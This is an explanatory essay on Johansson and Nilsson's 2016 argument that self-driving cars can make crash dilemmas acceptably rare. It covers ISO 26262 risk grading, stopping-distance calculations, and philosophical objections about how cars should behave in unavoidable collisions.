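# Rolf Johansson and Jonas Nilsson's argument that self-driving cars need not choose whom to kill

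## The crash dilemma and how car-safety engineers measure risk

In the 2016 workshop paper *Disarming the Trolley Problem*, safety engineers Rolf Johansson and Jonas Nilsson argue that self-driving cars do not need to choose whom to kill. They say that if a car keeps estimating how well it could cope with a surprise and drives accordingly, it will face such choices so rarely that the remaining risk is as low as the risks carmakers already accept from a vehicle's electronics.

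The paper appeared at CARS 2016, the 4th International Workshop on Critical Automotive Applications: Robustness and Safety, on 6 September 2016 in Gothenburg. The programme of the host conference, the 12th European Dependable Computing Conference, lists Johansson at SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden and Nilsson at Volvo Cars. The workshop was meant for researchers and practitioners who build safety-critical systems for cars. Most of the day went to software architecture, safety analysis and development methods, and no other talk had a moral question in its title.

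Johansson and Nilsson were answering a complaint common at the time, that the "trolley problem" was holding back self-driving cars. They had in mind cars with an automated driving system, which does all the driving for long periods while no human driver is responsible. The worry was about what can more plainly be called a crash dilemma, a situation in which every action open to the car seriously harms someone, so its behaviour determines who gets hurt.

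### From the runaway tram to the self-driving car

Philippa Foot (1967) introduced the trolley problem in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* to examine whether it matters morally that someone who causes a death foresees it but does not intend it. In her first case, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. In her second, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices would sacrifice one person to save five, yet most people would have the driver steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

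Foot bases her own explanation on duties. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure one man to help others, and the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson changed Foot's puzzle. A trolley driver rounds a bend, sees five workmen on the track and finds that his brakes have failed. He can turn onto a spur, where there is one workman. Thomson compared him with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. Everyone she asked thought the driver could turn the trolley, and no one thought the surgeon could operate. She then replaced the driver with a passer-by standing at the switch. A passer-by who does nothing lets five people die but kills no one, so throwing the switch would be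 wrong if killing one were always worse than letting five die. Thomson thought it was permissible. She used the name "Trolley Problem" for the question of why the passer-by may act when the surgeon may not.

People who wrote about cars kept the vehicle and mostly dropped the comparison. Like Johansson and Nilsson, they use "trolley problem" for any crash in which the car must hurt one party or another. They also kept the philosophers' assumption that the deaths are certain. Foot had noticed that this was artificial. In real life, she remarked, the man on the track would hardly ever be certain to die, since he might find a foothold at the side of the tunnel and cling on.

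A well-known version for cars came from Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he called it the tunnel problem. You are riding in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road, fast approaching a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road but trips and falls in the middle of the lane, blocking the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

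Millar was less interested in which of these is right than in who should decide. He compared the case to end-of-life decisions in medicine, where doctors generally leave a deeply personal choice to the patient. On this view, an engineer who fixes the outcome in advance for every buyer is being paternalistic. Millar wanted designers to let the person in the car state a preference in many such cases, though he accepted that asking about every possible crash would be unworkable. Robohub's *My autonomous car, my safety* reports that when the site put the tunnel problem to its readers, 64% said the car should go straight on, 36% said it should swerve, and almost half found the choice easy. A poll of a robotics site's own readers shows little about the public at large, but it does show that people can disagree about the case even when they find it easy to decide.

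In Millar's story, the car's speed is fixed before the choice begins. Millar does not explain why the car was approaching a narrow tunnel too fast to stop for something lying in its entrance, and Johansson and Nilsson later asked a similar question. Others doubted the comparison with the trolley problem on different grounds. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (July 2016), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids called the analogy tempting and set out to criticise it, though they held that cars do need instructions for unavoidable collisions.

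### What people said they wanted

The best-known evidence on public opinion comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016). A 2015 preprint reported three surveys, and the version published in *Science* in June 2016 reported six. The researchers ran the six surveys online between June and November 2015, recruiting 1,928 US residents on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paying them 25 cents each. They excluded from the analysis anyone who failed a simple check question about the traffic scene, typically a tenth of the sample.

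In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how cars should be programmed, participants gave a median answer of 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties). The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

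Participants answered differently when asked about buying such a car. In the third survey, they imagined themselves in the car with another person, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality. But when asked how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale of 1 to 100, they gave a median of 50 for one that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative. The same split appeared in the fourth survey, where participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for the participants' own.

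Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person gains by opting out of an arrangement that would be best for everyone if all joined. The usual remedy is regulation, so they asked about it in their last two surveys. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the switch to cars that crash less often.

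The participants did not necessarily represent the American public, and they were stating intentions about a product that hardly anyone could yet buy. The researchers warned that opinions at such an early stage might not last. The scenarios also contained no uncertainty about whether people would die if the car swerved or stayed on course. The results therefore concern what people prefer once a dilemma has arrived, and include no estimate of how often one will. Bonnefon and colleagues granted that such situations appear unlikely, but replied that with millions of cars on the road even unlikely events will happen. That may well be true, but how much it matters depends on how often they happen, and safety engineers have a procedure for taking that frequency into account.

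### Three levels of driving

Engineers and psychologists commonly divide driving into three levels, which *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017) describes in terms of safety. The strategic level covers the whole journey, such as choosing a route with fewer pedestrians. The tactical level covers how to drive in the next few seconds, such as how much distance to leave behind the car in front. The operational level covers the actions themselves, such as seeing an obstacle and pressing the brake. A car's operational capability is what it can sense and do at a given moment, including how far it can see and how hard it can brake.

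Driver assistance functions, such as automatic emergency braking, work only at the operational level. They help a driver who remains responsible and still chooses the speed and the gap to the car ahead. An automated driving system also makes these tactical decisions, so it can match them to its operational capability. Khastgir and colleagues describe this as requiring only what the sensors and brakes can deliver. Human drivers do the same when they slow down in fog.

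On this view, the tunnel problem leaves out every tactical decision that led to the dilemma. It starts when the car has only an operational choice left, which is whether to steer.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic functions in road vehicles. The third part of its 2018 edition, *Road vehicles*, sets out a fixed order of steps for deciding how safe a function must be. Engineers first define the function, then identify its hazards and the situations in which those hazards could matter. They then classify each combination of hazard and situation, and derive safety goals.

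Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, explain the steps in more detail; the second author is the Johansson of the 2016 paper. A hazard is a potential source of injury that arises when the function malfunctions. A hazard together with a driving situation makes a hazardous event, and it is the event that engineers rate, because the same fault can be harmless in a car park and deadly on a main road. They give three ratings:

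- severity, for how badly the event could injure people
- exposure, for how often the car is in that situation
- controllability, for how well the driver or others involved could still avoid the accident

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D setting the strictest requirements for development and testing. Events that fall below A are labeled QM, for quality management, meaning ordinary care in development is enough. For every event with an ASIL, the engineers must then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the vehicle that has the same ASIL as the event.

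For example, Warg and colleagues mention an electronically controlled brake that, because of a fault, can decelerate the car at no more than 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. Suppose a normal car, without the fault, can reach 8. The braking distance from speed *v* at deceleration *a* is *v*²/(2*a*), so at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, the normal car stops in about 39 metres and the faulty one in about 78. If the driver brakes when a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, the normal car stops just in time, while the faulty car reaches the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

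Severity is therefore at the top of the scale. In a sample set of rules from Khastgir and colleagues, a car doing more than 16 km/h that hits a pedestrian walking at an ordinary pace is already rated S3, the highest severity. Controllability is poor, since a driver who presses the pedal and gets half the expected braking has less than two seconds to avoid the accident some other way. To rate exposure, the engineers have to establish how often a driver needs to brake much harder than 4 metres per second squared to avoid an accident. With the other two ratings at their worst, the standard's table gives a grade of D where exposure is highest, and C, B and A as the situation becomes rarer. The resulting safety goal might be that no fault may reduce braking below what the driver demands, and it would carry the grade from the table.

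Two of the ratings depend on a human driver. Exposure is based on how people typically drive, and controllability is based on the driver's ability to react. An automated driving system replaces the driver and determines how the car is typically driven, which matters greatly to Johansson and Nilsson's argument.

The grades are also less objective than they look. Khastgir and colleagues point out that they rest on expert opinion, so two experts may rate the same event differently, and one expert may rate it differently on another day. The grades also depend on how finely engineers divide up the situations. A few broad hazardous events tend to get high grades, because each is graded by its worst case, while with a longer, more detailed list, some parts of the system may get a lower grade. This matters because a high ASIL makes development more expensive.

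The standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It rules out unreasonable risk, but no stage of the procedure requires that the brakes never fail. Warg and colleagues picture this principle as a limit on how often an injury may happen, which falls as injuries get worse. A scratch may happen fairly often and a death only very rarely, but the permitted frequency of a death is still above zero. An ASIL indicates how much more engineers must do to bring an event under that limit, and the risk that remains after they have done so counts as acceptable. Thomson's driver, whose brakes failed on the bend, would be one of the remaining cases. Johansson and Nilsson hold that the same kind of limit should apply to the crash dilemma, and that the car can keep such dilemmas rare enough to meet it by the way it drives.

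## Johansson and Nilsson's case: drive so that surprises can be handled

Johansson and Nilsson state their argument in a few sentences in the abstract of their 2016 paper. The numbered version below is a reconstruction. Its claims come from the abstract, but most of the reasons connecting them come from later papers on the same problem, some of which Johansson co-wrote.

1. Engineers must design every safety-critical product so that dangerous situations are acceptably improbable. A self-driving car is such a product and a crash dilemma is such a situation, so the probability of a dilemma must be acceptably low.
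2. An automated driving system makes the tactical decisions itself, and so has a large influence on the situations it gets into.
3. The system can therefore estimate what it could cope with if something surprising happened now, and drive so that it could cope.
4. Some surprises will still be too much for it. If engineers limit that risk in much the same way as they do for other safety goals, Johansson and Nilsson conclude, they can argue that what is left of the trolley problem is as small as any other accepted risk from the vehicle's electronics.

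Johansson and Nilsson replace the question of what a car should do when it has no good option with the question of how often that happens. Someone could accept all four steps of their argument and still have no opinion on whether the car in Millar's tunnel problem should hit the child or the wall.

The estimate in step 3 depends on how much clear road the car can see, how quickly it reacts and how hard it can brake. The car does not have to predict that a child will run out of a particular gateway, but it does have to drive as though something might appear at the edge of its view. Driving instructors give learners much the same advice about blind bends and parked vans.

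### A child steps out from behind a parked car

A simple calculation shows what this involves. It is an illustration with round numbers and does not come from the paper. Suppose a car is passing a row of parked vehicles, and a child may step into its path *d* metres ahead. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the car stops in time if the distance it covers during its reaction time *t*, plus its braking distance, is no more than *d*:

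*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

With a reaction time of half a second, the highest safe speeds are as follows.

| Distance to the child | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 7 m/s² | about 41 km/h |
| 5 m | 7 m/s² | about 20 km/h |
| 15 m | 4 m/s² (weakened brakes) | about 33 km/h |

At 50 km/h, the car with good brakes needs almost 21 metres to stop. If the child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car is still doing about 32 km/h when it reaches the child. Even at 45 km/h, only 4 km/h above the safe speed, it reaches the child at about 21 km/h. These figures assume full braking, so the car can avoid the child only by steering. If a cyclist is where it would have to steer, it faces a crash dilemma. At 41 km/h there is no dilemma, because the car can stop before it reaches the child.

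The car can adjust its distance from the parked vehicles as well as its speed. If it keeps a metre further away from them, a child running at 3 metres per second is in full view for a third of a second before entering the car's path. A car that uses that time to react can pass at about 48 km/h and still stop for a child who enters its path 15 metres ahead.

All this depends on the car estimating its own capabilities correctly. If the brakes have weakened to 4 m/s² but the system still assumes 7 and drives at 41 km/h, the car will hit the child at about 27 km/h. As a remedy for reduced capability, Klomp, Jonasson and colleagues (2019), some of them engineers at Volvo, discuss restricting the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system may drive.

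An error about the distance is just as dangerous. If the car counts on 15 metres and the child steps out at 10, it hits the child at about 30 km/h. Engineers have less information to work with here. *A Strategy for Assessing Safe Use of Sensors in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Johansson, Alissa and colleagues, 2017), which Nilsson also co-wrote, starts from the difficulty of showing that a car's sensing is good enough for every scenario that might occur. Step 3 of the argument is therefore hard to prove for any actual car.

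### Why driver assistance has the harder task

An automatic emergency brake cannot make the car approach the parked vehicles more slowly, because the driver chooses the speed. If the driver passes them at 50 km/h, the brake can only reduce the impact speed to 32 km/h.

Khastgir and colleagues hold that functional safety, the discipline that ISO 26262 covers, is harder to achieve for driver assistance than for an automated driving system, though they acknowledge the view that driver assistance is technically easier to build. With driver assistance, the human and the function both make operational choices, without a clear division of roles. An automated driving system makes these choices alone, so its designers can compensate for weaker sensors or brakes by making it drive more cautiously.

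Warg and colleagues describe an emergency braking situation that is very close to a crash dilemma. A pedestrian is in front of the car and a heavy truck is behind it. The car may hit the pedestrian unless it brakes hard, in which case the truck may run into it. They see no obvious way to specify a braking function that avoids both collisions. An emergency braking function can be dangerous even when it works exactly as intended, and a separate standard, ISO/PAS 21448, deals with dangers of that kind.

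The buyer of an automated driving system gets a different promise. Engineers can specify that the system will "drive safely from A to B", and Warg and colleagues regard that specification as safe by definition. The engineers still have to analyse every way the real car might fall short of it.

This definition helps organise the engineers' work, but a truck can still follow an automated car as closely as any other, and the truck's driver decides how closely. The automated system does have more ways to prepare, such as slowing down early and gently when it sees people near the road, or changing lanes to let the truck pass. The engineers must now count any collision as a failure and make such failures rare. But if the car has neither slowed down nor changed lanes in time, it must still either brake hard for the pedestrian or not, with the truck close behind, as in the emergency-braking example.

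### Adjusting the risk while driving

Khastgir and colleagues propose a way for a car to adapt while driving. They took the idea from the chemical industry, where a risk analysis done once was "frozen in time". Engineers there have since developed methods that recalculate probabilities from live plant data.

In their scheme, the designers give the function several modes, some with reduced capability, and turn the ratings of severity, exposure and controllability into fixed rules that a computer can apply without an expert's judgement. As it drives, the car looks for hazardous events, works out the current ASIL of each, and switches to a mode that lowers it. Slowing down can be enough to do this. Under the sample rules for severity, the rating for hitting a walking pedestrian falls from S3 to S2 at 16 km/h or less, and to S1 below 11 km/h.

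Warg and colleagues object that schemes of this type lack a clear goal for what a safe system is. The objection seems right, because a car can nearly always lower its risk further by slowing down, so it needs a standard for when the risk is low enough. The only standard in the 2016 abstract is "acceptably low". Four years later, Johansson and his co-authors proposed a way to quantify it.

### A budget for harm

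Johansson and Nilsson first explained why the existing hazard analysis was inadequate for automated driving. It bases exposure on how people typically drive, but an automated driving system's exposure depends on its own earlier decisions.

Warg and colleagues return to the faulty brake that can deliver only 4 m/s². An automated driving system that has information about this limit can adjust its driving, so the limit need not be dangerous. How often the system needs to brake harder than that also depends partly on its designers. If they set it to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will plan its driving so that it very rarely needs much more than 4 m/s². An analysis that took exposure as given and used it to decide how safely the car must behave would therefore be circular.

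They also object that, unless the system drives only in very limited conditions, the number of relevant situations is practically infinite, so nobody could show that a list of them was complete. The frequency of snow or pedestrians running across the street also varies with time and place, so an analysis that uses one figure everywhere may make the car needlessly cautious where the danger is low. Warg and colleagues would let the car use current information from its own sensors, roadside equipment or stored local statistics.

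Their alternative is the quantitative risk norm, a budget that states how often, at most, harm of each severity may occur. Engineers first divide outcomes into consequence classes and set a maximum frequency for each. In the paper's example there are three classes for injuries, from light injuries to deaths, and three for lesser events such as dented bodywork or a fright. The engineers then sort every possible incident into types. Three of these concern a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian:

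- I1 is a near miss, in which the car comes within a metre of the person at more than 10 km/h.
- I2 is a collision at less than 10 km/h, which causes light or moderate injuries.
- I3 is a collision at between 10 and 70 km/h, which can also kill.

The car that passed the parked vehicles at 41 km/h stopped just short of the child, but it was still doing about 13 km/h a metre away, so the event counts as a near miss of type I1 under this scheme. The car that passed at 50 km/h caused an I3.

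An incident type can count towards several classes. Write *f*(*j*,*k*) for the frequency with which incidents of type *k* lead to consequences in class *j*, and *F*(*j*) for the most that the norm allows in that class. With *n* incident types, the car meets the norm if

*f*(*j*,1) + *f*(*j*,2) + … + *f*(*j*,*n*) < *F*(*j*), for every class *j*

In the paper's example, 70% of the low-speed collisions, I2, cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Warg and colleagues stress that they made up their figures for illustration, and the frequencies that follow are also invented. If the engineers plan for 10 such collisions in every 100 million hours of driving, seven count as light injuries and three as moderate. If faster collisions add another three moderate injuries and the norm allows fewer than five, the total of six is too high. The engineers could bring it down to 4.8 by setting a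 stricter target of 6 low-speed collisions, which would also reduce the light injuries from these collisions from 7 to 4.2.

Each incident type yields one safety goal. For I2, the goal is to keep collisions under 10 km/h with vulnerable road users below the stated frequency. The goals don't specify how hard the car must be able to brake or how fast it may go, so one manufacturer can fit longer-range sensors and another can have its cars drive more slowly, provided both stay within the budget. The goals are also complete, because the engineers define the incident types so that every conceivable incident falls into exactly one.

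The norm has no separate limit for crash dilemmas, and it may not need one. Someone suffers serious harm whatever the car does in a dilemma, so every dilemma counts toward the norm's limits on serious injuries or deaths. A car that meets the norm therefore cannot face dilemmas more often than the norm allows such harm. This gives step 4 of the 2016 argument a definite meaning.

The argument is weakest when an incident involves several parties, as dilemmas often do. If an automated car brakes for a pedestrian and the truck behind it swerves into a third vehicle, the car has touched nobody. Warg and colleagues call this an induced incident and concede that such incidents may be harder to define clearly. They also assume for now that engineers can treat a crash with more than two parties as the sum of several two-party incidents. The budget limits dilemmas in the way just described only if the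 count includes the harm to everyone.

Warg and colleagues do not set the limits. They write that society and customers will accept only so much harm, and that a manufacturer's claims must not contradict the state of the art in industry and research.

### Malfunctions and other people

One objection to Johansson and Nilsson's comparison with "other safety goals today" is that ISO 26262 is about malfunctions, and a child running into the road is not a malfunction. The 2020 paper seems to strengthen the objection, since Johansson and his co-authors find the standard's hazard analysis unsuited to automated driving.

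This weakens the method more than the conclusion. The 2016 argument relies only on the principle behind the standard, that a risk is acceptable when harm of that severity is rare enough, whatever its cause. Warg and colleagues keep the principle but replace the analysis. Their budget covers software design errors, random hardware faults and the performance limits of sensors and brakes. If a car injures a child because it passed parked vehicles too fast, the injury counts against the budget just as it would if a brake had failed.

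The evidence is harder to carry over. A manufacturer can get a good estimate of how often a brake fails by testing it on a bench. To estimate the risk from surprises, it needs to know how often children run out from between parked vehicles, how far ahead of the car they do so, and how often the sensors miss them. Warg and colleagues point out that plenty of data exists on how a given type of collision injures people. That helps with dividing I2 into light and moderate injuries, but not with estimating how often a new kind of driver will have an I2.

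Warg and colleagues expect redundant sensors to help. One requirement is that the car must not overestimate the area ahead that is free of pedestrians. To use illustrative numbers again, if one sensing system misses a pedestrian once in a thousand encounters, and a second, independent system does the same, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters. Under ISO 26262, components with such modest reliability might not qualify for any ASIL, whereas a quantitative budget can count the contribution of each. But the multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently, and heavy fog may make both fail at once.

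Another way to deal with surprises that other people cause is to ask who behaved improperly. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) define a proper response to danger and prove that if all cars follow it, none will collide. The researchers also require the car to make its "best effort" to prevent an accident when someone else fails to respond properly. But avoiding one accident must not lead to another, and the duty must not oblige the car to drive extremely slowly all the time.

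Warg and colleagues reply that the model leaves out how often incidents happen and how severe they are. For example, if a driver pulls out without looking and the automated car hits the other vehicle despite its best effort, the car has responded properly under the formal model, but under the risk norm the injuries count against its budget whoever was at fault. Johansson and Nilsson's argument needs injuries to be counted as the risk norm counts them, because the car still faces a dilemma even when somebody else has caused it.

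### "Acceptably low" and "never"

IBTimes UK's *Self-driving cars to affect UK motor insurance industry, warns Volvo chief* reports a bolder version of the argument from Volvo's Trent Victor, who said that self-driving cars would never get into situations that call for an ethical decision. Readers could easily take the title of the 2016 paper, which says that self-driving cars "do not Need to Choose Whom to Kill", to mean the same thing.

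No car could keep that promise, because the safe speed given by the stopping-distance formula falls as *d* gets smaller. If a child may step out one metre ahead, the car can go no faster than about 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. If the child may step out right at the bumper, no speed above zero is safe, so the car can never pass a parked vehicle.

The claim in the abstract is weaker and much easier to defend, partly because many of the surprises the car cannot handle are not dilemmas. At 50 km/h, with the half-second reaction time used above, the car travels about 7 metres before it can brake or steer. If the child steps out closer than that, the car has no choice to make, and if the child is more than about 21 metres away, the car can stop. A dilemma can arise only in the 14 metres between, where the car cannot stop but may still be able to steer.

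The length of that stretch is the braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*), which is proportional to the square of the speed. At 30 km/h it is about 5 metres. If a child is equally likely to step out at any distance, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h removes nearly two thirds of the cases in which the car might have to choose whom to hit.

The remaining cases are possible because the claim is "acceptably low", not "never". Warg and colleagues write that setting a budget for deaths and injuries is "essentially saying we're allowed to kill and injure these many persons" per hour of operation. They expect this to be controversial, but answer that current standards already imply as much, only less openly. However strict it is, though, a limit on how often people may die does not specify what a car should do when it has a child in front of it, a cyclist beside it and too little road left to stop.

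## The case that a car must still be told how to crash

Nyholm and Smids start from the fact that no self-driving car can be perfectly safe, which Johansson and Nilsson also accept. A car is heavy and fast, so it often cannot stop in time, and it shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers who may change direction without warning. It also cannot hand control to its passengers at the last moment, because people take too long to switch their attention to the road. Nyholm and Smids conclude that engineers must program the car for collisions it cannot avoid. They call failing to do so "an unacceptable omission", because it means knowingly giving up some control over what happens in traffic.

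### A truck leaves its lane

In their main example, a self-driving car is carrying five people when a heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads straight for them. The car calculates that the impact will kill all five unless it swerves onto the pavement, where it will most likely kill an elderly pedestrian.

Slowing down for parked vehicles works because the car cannot see what is behind them, and because stopping short of a child is enough to protect the child. But the car can see the truck the whole time, and stopping does not get the car out of the truck's way. Suppose both vehicles are doing 50 km/h and the truck crosses the line when it is 30 metres away. They meet about 1.1 seconds later. If the car reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s², it has slowed to about 34 km/h by then. Even if the car had been standing still, the truck would have hit it at 50 km/h.

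Johansson and Nilsson could reply that a manufacturer can limit the car's operational design domain to roads with a central barrier. On other roads, the car can slow down when an oncoming truck starts to drift. These measures make the case rarer, but no rule about how far the car can see will eliminate it on ordinary two-way roads.

### If such cases never happened

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers critics who dismiss these cases because they will not happen. Keeling sets out the critics' argument as follows:

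- P1: Trolley cases are relevant to what morality requires when harm to someone is unavoidable and the car must distribute it among people with conflicting interests.
- P2: Automated vehicles will not encounter dilemmas like these.
- C: Therefore, trolley cases are irrelevant to the question of which values a car's software should reflect.

Critics usually reply that P2 is false. For example, a bus on a two-lane bridge may swerve into the car's lane, leaving the car to either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Keeling finds such cases plausible, but mentions the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's doubt that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face a dilemma, while at speeds high enough to create one, it is unlikely to have the control to carry a decision out.

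Keeling therefore grants P2 for the sake of argument and attacks the inference to C, which requires a further premise, P3, that a type of case is relevant only if cars will encounter it. Keeling rejects P3 by comparing trolley cases to the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law still helps us understand real ones. Similarly, an idealised crash may show which features of an action matter morally.

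In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the people in the crowd. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the motorcyclist but save the crowd. Someone who thinks only the amount of harm matters would have to say the car must ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, which suggests that doing harm is morally different from allowing it.

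Johansson and Nilsson could accept both the bus example and Keeling's points. The bus on the bridge is a good answer to the claim that dilemmas are impossible. It does not refute the weaker claim that a car can make them acceptably rare, because one plausible example does not show how often dilemmas occur. Keeling's objection to P3 applies however rare dilemmas are, but it establishes only that trolley cases can help people work out what matters, not that the car needs a procedure for choosing victims. Keeling even accepts a decisive objection to algorithms that would take trolley cases as their input, partly because the car will not know for certain how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive.

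Nyholm has come to view the comparison between trolley cases and real crashes more favourably. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, argues that it is useful even if it only brings out the differences between the two.

### The car will do something anyway

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford mechanical engineer who worked on the problem with Ford, raises a more direct difficulty for Johansson and Nilsson. The formal safety model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues has no explicit rule for dilemmas. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes argues that a car following this model "would nevertheless behave in some way" in an unavoidable collision, whether by design or as a by-product of its other rules. Hübner and White made much the same point earlier in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018).

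Suppose the software scores each possible path by how violently the car's occupants would be thrown forward. If the car must hit either a parked van or a cyclist, it will hit the cyclist, who is lighter and would jolt the occupants less. Nobody at the company decided that the car should hit cyclists rather than vans, but it behaves as if somebody had. Making such crashes rarer does not change what the car does in them, so engineers who never examine them are still setting a policy without knowing what it is.

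Gerdes bases his own solution on traffic law rather than on weighing lives. As courts interpret it, traffic law gives drivers a duty of care towards other road users. If a cyclist turns in front of the car, the car must do everything it physically can to avoid a collision, and it may cross a double yellow line if no one is coming the other way. But it may not swerve into a driver who has done nothing wrong, because it tries to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, in this case the cyclist.

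This helps less when nobody created the conflict. Gerdes acknowledges that a falling tree or a sinkhole can also cause a collision. In the truck case, keeping the pedestrian out of the collision means the passengers suffer for the truck driver's mistake, though they did nothing wrong either.

### Why braking in a straight line is usually safer

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, accepts that a car may be unable to avoid a crash but denies that it then faces a dilemma. In Davnall's standard case, a well-maintained car can either brake in a straight line and hit one thing or swerve while braking and hit another, neither of them a vehicle on the road. Davnall argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky.

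The main reason is tyre grip. While a tyre rolls, the patch of rubber touching the road does not slide over it, and static friction holds it in place. Static friction has a maximum. If the forces on the tyre exceed it, the tyre starts to slide, and only the weaker kinetic friction is left to slow or turn the car. Braking and steering both draw on the same maximum. In the usual textbook form, if the tyres can supply a total acceleration of at most *A*, then

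(braking)² + (steering)² ≤ *A*²

If *A* is 7 m/s² and the car uses 4 m/s² for steering, it has about 5.7 m/s² left for braking. A swerving car therefore either slows down less than it could or risks a skid.

Small differences in speed greatly affect a pedestrian's risk of death. Davnall cites research in which the risk at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 and more than five times the risk at 30. A skidding car may also spin and hit something side-on. At 30 miles per hour, the driver's risk of death is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact on the driver's side.

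Grip also limits when a swerve can work. The table uses round numbers that are not Davnall's to show the distance a car needs, after it has reacted, either to stop or to move two metres sideways using all its grip to steer. A real car would need more room to swerve because it takes time to begin turning and must straighten up afterwards.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m aside |
|---|---|---|
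| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 6.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 10.5 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 21 m |

At 30 km/h, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop is also too close to steer around it. At 50 km/h, there is a stretch of only three or four metres where the car could steer around the obstacle but not stop, much less than the 14 metres in which it can still do something. This supports Johansson and Nilsson's argument, because a car that slows down in town largely removes the option of steering clear, which creates the dilemma. On a fast road, though, the stretch is more than 30 metres long. There, the case against swerving depends on the danger of losing control and on how little information the car has.

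Davnall describes many things a car wouldn't know. Its sensors detect a crowd from the side and may miss the people at the back. They cannot measure how frail someone is under a coat. Children who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement, into the path of a swerving car. Some of the missing information would require constant surveillance of everyone near a road. These gaps make it unlikely that a car could establish that swerving would do less harm, but they don't justify the "always" in Davnall's conclusion. Better sensors and maps would weaken the argument further.

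The argument also covers only single-vehicle crashes. Davnall calls the truck case "absurdly complex" and accepts that mounting a low kerb may be safer if there is room. Braking hard is at least unlikely to make matters worse, because it gives the truck driver more room to correct the mistake.

Davnall cites Johansson and Nilsson's paper for the idea of slowing down where lanes are narrow or corners sharp, so that an emergency stop does not carry the car out of its lane. The two arguments are complementary, since the car makes an emergency stop when careful driving has not been enough, and driving carefully beforehand makes that stop more likely to work.

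### Keeping bystanders out of it

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a similar rule by a moral argument that also applies to the truck. In one case, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs across and gets clear of the approaching car's lane. Five follow too late and are still in the lane, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement.

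Even people who would divert a trolley to save five will probably object to hitting the person on the pavement. Lawlor attributes this to the pavement being a safe space, which cars may not enter if doing so puts someone at risk. The first runner is also in a safe space, because there was no traffic on that side of the road. So the car should brake and stay in its lane.

A safe space limits what the car may do, but the car has no duty to make that space as safe as possible. For example, it need not ram a stray vehicle that is heading for pedestrians. The inside of the car is also a safe space, so the car should not drive off a cliff to save five people who have run into the road. Lawlor does not want the car to judge who is to blame, since it could hardly tell whether someone stepped into the road or was blown there by the wind.

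The rule is hardest to accept when the risks are very unequal. In Lawlor's version of the truck case, staying in lane carries a 90% chance of a collision, in which each of the five passengers has a 40% chance of dying. Swerving carries a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian. On average, 1.8 people die if the car stays in lane and 0.01 if it swerves, yet Lawlor says that it should not swerve. Lawlor compares this to a surgeon exposing a healthy patient, without consent, to a 1% risk of death to save five others. Lawlor would permit only a negligible risk, "very significantly less" than 1%, and does not say where the limit lies.

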